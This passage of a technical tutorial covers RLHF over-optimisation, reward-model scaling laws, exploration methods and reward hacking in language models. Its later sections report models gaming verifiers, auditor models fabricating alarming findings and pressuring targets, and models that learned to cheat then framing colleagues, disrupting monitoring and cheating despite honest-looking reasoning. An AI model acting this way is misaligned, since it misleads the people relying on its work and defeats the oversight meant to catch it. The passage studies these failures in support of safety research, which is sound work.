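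Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL improves on GRPO by an average of 10.0% and on PPO by 5.1% across six mathematics benchmarks. But when Li and Li trained Qwen2.5-7B with FlowRL and GRPO, both averaged 37.28, compared with 40.08 for their own method, LAD. Their experiments included dynamic sampling and clip-higher, which may have made GRPO a stronger baseline.

LAD uses a target based on advantages:

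$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{A(y)/\eta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts, and $\eta$ controls how far one update should go. With an advantage of 1 and $\eta = 1$, LAD stops increasing an answer's probability once it has risen by a factor of about 2.7. In the test with 50 options, LAD recovered all three peaks. A GPT-4 model rated the variety of solutions to AIME problems at 2.58 for LAD, 2.38 for FlowRL and 2.04 for GRPO. LAD and GRPO needed similar resources for training.

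Each LAD update starts from the latest policy, so small differences can accumulate. If two answers have advantages of 1 and 0.8 in every round, their odds change by a factor of only $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ each time. After 50 rounds, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, as in the earlier example. LAD slows the narrowing and makes it more orderly but doesn't guarantee that answers will stay varied over a long run. Li and Li tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters and on tasks with verifiable rewards.

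Neither method measures whether two high-scoring answers differ in substance, so a policy can match its target by spreading probability over rewordings of the same answer. Both methods also preserve some probability for flawed answers that the scorer rates highly.

### When one answer is enough

Users often want narrow output. A request for a drug dose or the capital of France should get the same correct content every time, and a program that calls a tool needs a predictable format. Kirk and colleagues consider variety less important for summarisation than for a chatbot, and suggest supervised fine-tuning over RLHF for writing stories and generating varied test attacks on a model. A request to simulate a coin toss calls for an exact mix of answers, with heads half the time.

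Variety can also be useful during training even when the finished model should be consistent. A math problem may have one correct answer but several useful proofs, and a model that explores them all may learn to solve harder problems later. A developer can then make the finished model more consistent by lowering the sampling temperature, but recovering lost variety is harder. Li and colleagues sampled their GRPO and DARLING models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and DARLING gave the better combination of quality and variety at both model sizes, so raising the temperature did not make up for the variety lost with GRPO.

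## Sampling against a learned reward model

Wider and more varied sampling helps only if the reward model scores the new answers correctly, and often it doesn't. A reward model learns mostly from answers that the policy wrote before training, so its scores are most reliable for the kinds of answer that the starting policy writes often. If the longer answer was better in nearly every labelled pair, the reward model will give high scores to long answers, including ones far longer than any that people compared. When the policy samples such answers, they receive high rewards, and training makes them more common. The result is *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure levels off or falls.

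### How a wider search finds the errors

Over-optimisation can happen without any training. In *best-of-n sampling*, a program draws $n$ answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers correctly, and these scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining one in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a score of 5, although its real quality is −2.

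| Answers sampled | Chance that a flawed answer wins | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.74 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

Sampling more answers yields better ones up to about 100 samples. Beyond that, the search mostly finds answers that exploit the reward model's flaw. This change can't be detected from the average score, which rises all the way down the table.

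Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so the flaw still appears in one answer in 1,000 however often the program searches. Under reinforcement learning, the flaw can become more common, like the cheat in the earlier toy model. If a group of 16 rollouts contains one flawed answer, that answer typically gets an advantage of about +3 under GRPO, more than three times that of the best ordinary answer.

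Ordinary noise in the scores does less damage. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer is its score, measured from the average, times

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

When the variance of the reward model's error is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality can fall only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from familiar answers, or if they tend to come with poor quality, as in the table.

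### How far best-of-n moves from the starting model

To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers need a common measure of how far each has moved from the starting model. The usual choice is the KL divergence, and for best-of-n it has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

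$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$. For $n = 16$, this gives $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). Sampling 1,000 answers covers 5.9 nats, and 60,000 covers 10. Once $n$ is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7.

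The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the formula as an upper bound on the distance.

### The gold-standard experiment

Measuring how real quality changes along this path would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They generated 100,000 comparisons by scoring pairs of answers with it and always labelling the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the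 gold model.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on both the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

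Proxy reward models held up better under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

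Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The gold model also makes the experiment simpler than real-world training, because it is always consistent and, by definition, never wrong. Human judges can prefer an answer that only looks good, and the experiment leaves out this second source of error.

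In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### How many labels a given distance needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

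$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The proof treats each answer's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution. Comparisons then provide no information about answers outside the data, so all the gain must come from choosing among the at most $2M$ answers in it. The best of $2M$ normal draws lies at most $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. A separate argument limits the gain from a divergence of $K$ to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement but can still exploit errors in the reward model.

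To test the rule, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Best-of-n chose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. Peak quality still grew slowly when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

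If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Doubling the labels would justify about 0.7 nats of extra distance, about as much as doubling $n$ adds in best-of-n. Real reward models do generalize from one answer to similar ones, so the independence assumption is too pessimistic in that respect. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule only on best-of-n and on a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty. They did not train a policy.

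### What a KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the answers that the reward model scores accurately. The earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ shows how much this helps in the toy example. At $\beta = 2$, flawed answers make up 1.1% of the output and average quality is 0.47. At $\beta = 1$, the flawed share is 8.3%, but quality rises to 0.75 because the ordinary answers are better. At $\beta = 0.5$, flawed answers make up 75% of the output and quality drops to −1.0. A penalty of the right strength prevents most of the damage, but the developer cannot determine that strength from the reward model's scores.

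In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. The penalty slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point, but at any given distance it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate, while training with only an entropy bonus was fragile. The workable KL distance also varied with model size, so a setting that suits a small test model may not suit the full-size one.

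### When reward errors have heavy tails

The penalty can fail completely if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, such a policy may be no more useful than the starting policy.

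The proof constructs this policy by copying the starting model almost everywhere but making answers with extreme scores slightly more likely. If the probability of a set of answers rises from $p$ to $a$, with both small and $a$ much larger than $p$, the KL divergence from the starting model is about $a \log(a/p)$. Suppose a score exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-x}$ in the light-tailed one. Each change in the table raises the average reward by about 10 or more.

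| Scores above | New share of answers | KL cost with a heavy tail | KL cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.16 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve the same gain in reward with almost no KL divergence by relying on ever rarer and more extreme errors. At least 99% of its answers still come from the old distribution, so their quality hardly changes. If the errors are light-tailed, the divergence stays at 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality.

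The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the starting model, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored thousands of random and model-written texts, then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these sequences in 1% of its answers would diverge from the starting model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

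However, quality can still collapse with light-tailed errors if those errors depend on quality. This happens in the toy example, even though no flawed answer scores above 5. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why OpenAI's experiment showed over-optimisation.

Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it also removes real differences between answers above the cap. For example, if a trading program's reward leaves out very large gains and losses, training won't teach it to avoid a ruinous bet. A cap therefore suits tasks where extreme scores are more likely to be errors than successes.

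### Using uncertainty to choose labels

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar answers alike. A developer who knows which scores are uncertain can adjust only those, in either direction. *Optimism* raises them, so that the policy samples the uncertain answers and people can label them. *Pessimism* lowers them, so that training avoids those answers.

Optimism can help because ordinary sampling may never produce the answer whose label would most improve the reward model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can happen even with only two possible answers. If the starting model rarely gives the better one, collecting labels on the policy's own samples can fail for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$.

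Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round, the current policy and the reference model each write an answer, and a judge picks the better one. The new policy then minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right)$$

Here $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers, $\tilde y_i$ is the reference model's answer, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the optimism. The second sum is ordinary DPO, which fits the policy to the labels. The first sum lowers the probability of answers the reference model already writes, which leaves more probability for untried answers.

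In theory, the number of labels XPO needs does not depend on how well the starting model covers the good answers. This guarantee assumes that the optimiser finds the minimum. The extra term makes the minimum hard to find, which is consistent with the computational limits that Foster and colleagues later proved. The experiment used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and three rounds of labels from a preference model.

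| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

Xie and colleagues caution that scores on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard can differ by 3 to 4 points between repeated runs, so gains of about 2 points may be due to chance.

In a larger test, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They attached 100 small networks to a single reward model to estimate its uncertainty. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. Each of the 100 networks predicts the chance that a judge would prefer one answer to another, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.

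The networks can agree that a comparison is close. If all 100 predict a 50% chance that the judge prefers the first response, the variance is zero, and a label would probably reveal little beyond the judge's indifference. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the label shows which half is right. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the algorithm rated "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral" as the most informative.

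After every batch of 64 labels, the algorithm updates the reward model and then the policy. Earlier versions of such online training improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ to the signal for every answer, which becomes

$$P(\text{this answer beats the other}) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, an answer with an 80% chance of winning gets +0.35 instead of +0.30, and its rival gets −0.25 instead of −0.30.

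With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the win rate that standard training reached with 200,000 labels, all collected before the policy changed. Updating the two models continuously provided part of this saving, even without choosing informative pairs. The often-quoted 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation to a million labels, which nobody has tested. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and judged the final answers, so the tenfold saving still needs to be confirmed with human judges.

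### Lowering uncertain scores

Pessimism suits training with a fixed set of labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-n by replacing the score $\hat r$ with $\hat r - \lambda u$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. A common way to estimate uncertainty is with an *ensemble* of reward models trained separately on the same kind of data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles in the gold-standard setup.

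Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both attitudes from one formula:

$$\tilde r = \pm \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\pm r/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over the possible scores of one answer, for example those from the ensemble's members. The plus signs give an optimistic score and the minus signs a pessimistic one. As $\beta$ grows, both approach the plain average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the pessimistic score approaches the lowest in the ensemble. The pessimistic score is approximately the average minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, which is another common rule.

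Suppose three reward models all give answer A a score of 1, but give answer B scores of 4, 1 and −1. B's average is 1.33, so B ranks above A on the average score. At $\beta = 1$, B's optimistic score is 2.96 and its pessimistic score is −0.03, while A's are both 1, so A ranks above B only on the pessimistic score. Using the pessimistic score would reject B even if it were a new kind of good answer, and using the optimistic score would train the policy towards B even if the score of 4 were an error.

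Neither method can help, also, unless the reward models in the ensemble give different scores. If all three learned to favor longer answers from the same labels, they may all give a rambling answer a 4. The variance is then zero, so the pessimistic score is also 4 and equally wrong.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data can make reward hacking worse during later online training. It finds that keeping a policy close to its reference model does not reliably make it safer later, contrary to the usual assumption, when the hacking comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

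### Why optimism needs fresh labels

Optimism gives uncertain answers a bonus on the assumption that someone will check them. Suppose the reward model scores a flawed answer 5 points above an ordinary one, which implies a 99.3% chance that a judge will prefer it. If the judge prefers the ordinary answer, the correction to the reward model is about 150 times as large as it would be if the judge had agreed with the prediction. But this correction happens only if the judge sees the flawed answer. If labeling stops, the bonus remains, and training keeps reinforcing an answer because nobody has checked it.

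The Google DeepMind method limits this danger by using uncertainty only to decide which pair to label. The policy's training signal comes from the ordinary score, with no bonus for uncertainty.

Fresh labels reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, fitting a reward model and training the policy four times. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold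 scores remained.

Gao and colleagues had predicted this slowdown. If their reinforcement-learning curve starts over in each round, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

Results also depend on how the rounds share information. Fitting each reward model to all the labels collected so far worked best. Averaging the scores of earlier reward models was not significantly better than using only the latest one, although ensembles improved considerably when the reward models were larger. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version had lost entropy, and some never recovered.

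### Training an auditor

Work at Anthropic on automated auditors shows how the form of the reward affects what a policy can exploit. An *auditor* is a language model that questions another model to find unwanted behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as an auditor.

The first rewards scored each investigation separately. One measured how concerning the findings were when the auditor questioned ordinary production models. With this reward, Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings and to pressure its targets into confessions. The other, a yes-or-no reward for investigating targets whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour, produced aggressive, manipulative questioning. Across the two rewards, auditors also learned to announce conclusions they had not established.

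The researchers then switched to a *pairwise* reward, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This held up better, probably in part because the comparison cancels whatever the two investigations share. If both sound equally alarmed, the judge has to choose between them on other differences, such as better evidence. A pairwise judge can still be biased toward alarm, so one auditor could win by being slightly more alarming than the other.

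Pairwise comparison also had a problem that no judge could fix. If every target has a hidden behaviour, an auditor that always reports one never makes a false accusation. Rosu and Wang found that they had to include harmless targets to keep false accusations rare, and in their best version these made up half of each batch.

| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
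| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

Opus 4.6 is a larger Anthropic model without this training. Haiku's score for avoiding false accusations stayed at 99.6, and its realism score rose from 4.6 although the reward did not target realism separately. The trained auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, changing one aspect of a scenario at a time to see how the target's answers changed. It also did well on harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to get high scores from its judge.

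### Signs of over-optimisation and how to respond

The clearest sign of over-optimization is that the reward keeps rising while an independent rating of the same answers does not. The independent rating can come from new human judgements or from a larger reward model fitted to different labels. When the two diverge, the developer should stop training and return to the checkpoint with the best independent rating, which requires having saved checkpoints. If the policy has already deteriorated badly, results from Wolf and colleagues suggest that restarting from the original model is better than trying to repair the policy.

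Checking the reward model itself gives an earlier warning. Every few hundred steps, people can compare 200 pairs of answers from the current policy, and the developer can count how often the reward model agrees with their choices. A drop in agreement from 75% to 65% is about twice what chance would typically produce. To correct the reward model, the developer can add the new comparisons to all the old ones and refit it before training continues.

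Growing disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble means that the policy has reached answers on which the existing labels give little guidance. Any money for more labels is best spent on these answers. Without it, the developer can subtract the uncertainty from the score or shorten the run. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the reward models may share the same mistake.

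Sometimes the problem is visible in the text, as when answers get longer, open with the same flattering sentence or sound more alarmed from one checkpoint to the next. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Once developers notice such a feature, people can compare answers that differ mainly in that feature, and the reward model can learn from their labels how much weight to give it. If a few enormous scores are raising the average, the developer should read those answers first and consider limiting the reward.

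A judge or auditor may begin to give the same verdict on almost every case. If that verdict is right for every case in the training set, more training on those cases will not fix the problem, and the set needs cases where the verdict is wrong.

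## When sampling finds ways to cheat the task

A verifiable reward checks only part of what the developer wants, even though it has no learned scorer whose errors a policy could exploit. Software tests run a program on a limited set of inputs, and a comparison of final answers ignores the reasoning behind them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes models that had to infer logical rules from examples, such as a rule that trains carrying red cars go east. After reinforcement learning, the models stopped looking for rules and instead listed the right label for each example. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the labels were correct.

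### How a rare cheat turns up

A starting model may cheat so rarely that nobody notices, but a training run samples far more answers than any earlier test. At 512 rollouts per step, the chance that a cheat with probability $p$ per rollout appears at least once in $T$ steps is $1-(1-p)^{512T}$.

| How often the model cheats | Chance in one step | Chance within 100 steps | Chance within 10,000 steps |
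|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 5% | 99% |

The frequency is an average over all prompts. If a loophole exists in 1% of the tasks and the model uses it in 1% of its attempts at those tasks, its overall frequency is also 1 in 10,000.

How strongly training reinforces a discovered cheat depends on the other rollouts in its group. If a group of 16 contains one cheat and 15 failures, the cheat gets an advantage of +3.87 under GRPO. If eight of the other 15 rollouts solve the task honestly, its advantage is +0.88, and if all 15 do, it is zero. GRPO therefore reinforces cheats most on the hardest tasks, which developers select when they want the model to learn something new. Dynamic sampling, which drops groups whose scores are all the same, adds to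 this because one successful cheat keeps an otherwise failed group in the batch.

### Why cheating can spread suddenly

Reflection AI's growth law has the log-odds of a behaviour rising in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is its frequency. While the behaviour is rare, this means that

$$\frac{d\pi}{dt} \approx c\,\pi^2, \qquad \frac{1}{\pi(t)} \approx \frac{1}{\pi(0)} - ct$$

with a constant $c$ that depends on the reward gap and the training recipe. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes a time of $9{,}000/c$. The next tenfold increase takes $900/c$, and the one after that about $90/c$.

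If the first increase takes 900 steps, the cheat reaches half of all rollouts only about 100 steps later. A developer who reads 200 rollouts when 1 in 1,000 contains the cheat has an 18% chance of seeing an example. By the next reading, 100 steps later, the model may be cheating half the time. The law describes average growth, so sampling the cheat a few extra times by chance can shorten the long first phase.

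### Making cheats likely on purpose

Researchers who want to study what else a model learns when it learns to cheat can't wait for it to find an exploit by chance. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), a team at Anthropic used two methods to make discovery more likely: describing the exploits in the prompt, and training the model beforehand on invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. The team then trained the model on programming tasks where these exploits worked, taken from Anthropic's own production runs.

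Once it had learned to cheat, the model also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming exercises. This is called *emergent misalignment*: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds that nobody trained. According to Anthropic's measurements, the invented documents alone did not cause the misbehaviour, so the change came with the reinforcement learning.

Only Anthropic has access to that model and those tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used competitive programming problems and left three ways to make the tests report success without solving the problem. They found that cheating became more consistent when they removed the easier problems, until Anthropic's Sonnet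 4.5 solved only about 5% of the rest.

When the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat in most of their runs. Cheating was harder to produce when the models learned about the exploits from documents instead. After training on about 70,000 documents, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0% to 7%, but they very rarely used them unless the prompt encouraged it. To get any cheating, Golechha and colleagues had to increase exploration by enlarging the groups and raising the upper clip limit, which developers also do to find rare correct solutions. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did.

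The documents can also change how likely a model is to cheat. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic fine-tuned each pretrained model on one of two sets of fictional documents. One set portrayed its model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other portrayed it as not prone to it. The two sets shifted later cheating in opposite directions, even though neither demonstrated a cheat. Text about cheating in an ordinary pretraining corpus could therefore affect how soon a model finds its first exploit during a reinforcement-learning run.

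### What else the models learned

Golechha and colleagues then gave the models tests in which they could, for example, disrupt the monitoring of an AI system or frame a colleague. The overall score in the table is the average rate of misaligned behaviour across all the tests.

| Model that learned to cheat | How it knew the exploits | Overall score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
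| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |

Most of the effect comes from one test. The proper baseline for each model is the same training with the exploits disabled. The 7B model's baseline also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the most striking number in the table is less certain than it looks. The 32B model's increase over its baseline was significant. Unlike Anthropic, the team found that the documents alone raised the scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning.

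So the link appears in some models and is weak or absent in others. Golechha and colleagues suspect that three exploits were too few, because a model can memorise that many without becoming more likely to cheat in general. The model may also need to regard the exploits as wrong and as its own doing before it generalises from them. The researchers have not yet tested these explanations.

With a KL penalty of 0.02, an Olmo model often worked on the problem honestly in its reasoning and then submitted a cheat anyway. Without the penalty, it more often discussed the exploit openly in its reasoning. The researchers saw this difference in comparisons of single runs and do not claim that the penalty caused it. A reader of their report deleted the reasoning from one checkpoint's answers, and the model still cheated in 20 of 20 samples. Developers who look for cheating by reading a model's reasoning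 may therefore miss a cheat that has become automatic.

### Asking for the cheat

An *inoculation prompt* is a sentence in the training prompt that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves it out when deploying the model. In Anthropic's experiment, such prompts changed what the model carried over to other situations, but it still cheated in the training tasks.

The idea is that the prompt changes what a model learns from cheating. If the prompt forbids cheating, a successful cheat is also disobedient, and the update may strengthen whatever in the network produces disobedience generally. If the prompt asks for the cheat, the model is following instructions. Golechha and colleagues describe the feared generalisation as a step from doing bad things to being a bad model, and cheating with permission no longer counts as doing a bad thing.

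The drawback of inoculation is more cheating during training. If permitting the cheat raises its initial frequency from 1 in 10,000 rollouts to 1 in 10, the first step of 512 rollouts will contain about 51 cheats, compared with about one every 20 steps under the unmodified prompt. A developer who inoculates accepts cheating during training and tries to limit the damage. This makes sense when the tasks probably contain undiscovered loopholes, but much less when they are sound.

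The evidence for inoculation prompting outside Anthropic is poor. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six prompts, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. The model learned to cheat with all six, soonest with those that encouraged it. Models trained with inoculation prompts then had the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring, the opposite of the method's intended effect. These runs used the KL penalty that was associated with less misalignment overall, so the differences were small and hard to interpret.

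Even after successful inoculation, a cue may still trigger the misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes stratified inoculation, a more selective form, and reports that it narrows such triggers and preserves the traits the developer wants to keep. Developers who use inoculation should test the finished model both without the inoculation prompt and with similar wording.

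### Exploring actions and exploring reasons

Inoculation tries to change the reasoning that accompanies a cheat, not the cheat itself. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* generalizes this distinction. During training, a model explores different actions, which the reward can score. It also explores different reasons for those actions and ways of seeing itself while it acts, and these differences mostly don't affect the reward. The essay argues that developers could therefore steer the second kind of exploration without keeping the model from high rewards, so training would be less likely to undo the steering.

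The two-behaviour arithmetic from earlier partly supports this. Suppose the reasoning in cheating rollouts of kind $a$ treats the tests as the user's actual requirement, while in kind $b$ it sets out to fool the user. If both always pass and a prompt makes $a$ nine times as common as $b$, the reward does not counteract this difference, and further training widens it. But suppressing both kinds does not remove any reward advantage they have over honest work, so training favours them whenever they reappear.

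The argument depends on the two kinds scoring exactly the same. Suppose the scheming kind, $b$, passes 95% of the time and $a$ passes 90%. While half of all rollouts still fail, with 45% of kind $a$ and 5% of kind $b$, the pushes are +0.201 for $a$ and +0.025 for $b$, so $a$'s lead grows. Once the failures are gone and the ratio is still 9 to 1, the pushes are −0.0045 and +0.0045, and the scheming kind gains slowly for as long as training continues. Steering reasons is therefore easier than blocking rewards when the reasons make no difference to performance, and a developer would have to measure whether they do.

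The essay itself raises a second difficulty, which is that training may change only what the model writes about its reasons. A model could learn to describe every exploit as an honest attempt to help while the computation behind the exploit stays the same. The unfaithful reasoning in the Olmo runs looks much like this.

### Honest answers that teach cheating

If reasons matter separately from actions, training on flawless actions with bad reasons should do harm. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout tested this with a technique they call *re-contextualization*. They sampled answers to programming tasks with a prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded all the answers that cheated, and trained the model on the rest with the encouraging prompt removed. The model cheated more afterwards, even on new tasks of the same kind.

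Since the final answers were honest, the cause must be elsewhere in the text. About half of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Suppose only 10% of passages stated this intention under a neutral prompt, and the model cheats on 20% of later tasks when it has the intention and 1% when it doesn't. Raising the intention's frequency from 10% to 32% would then raise the cheating rate from 2.9% to 7.1%, even though every training example was clean. This is a case of trait hitchhiking in which the trait is a way of thinking about the task.

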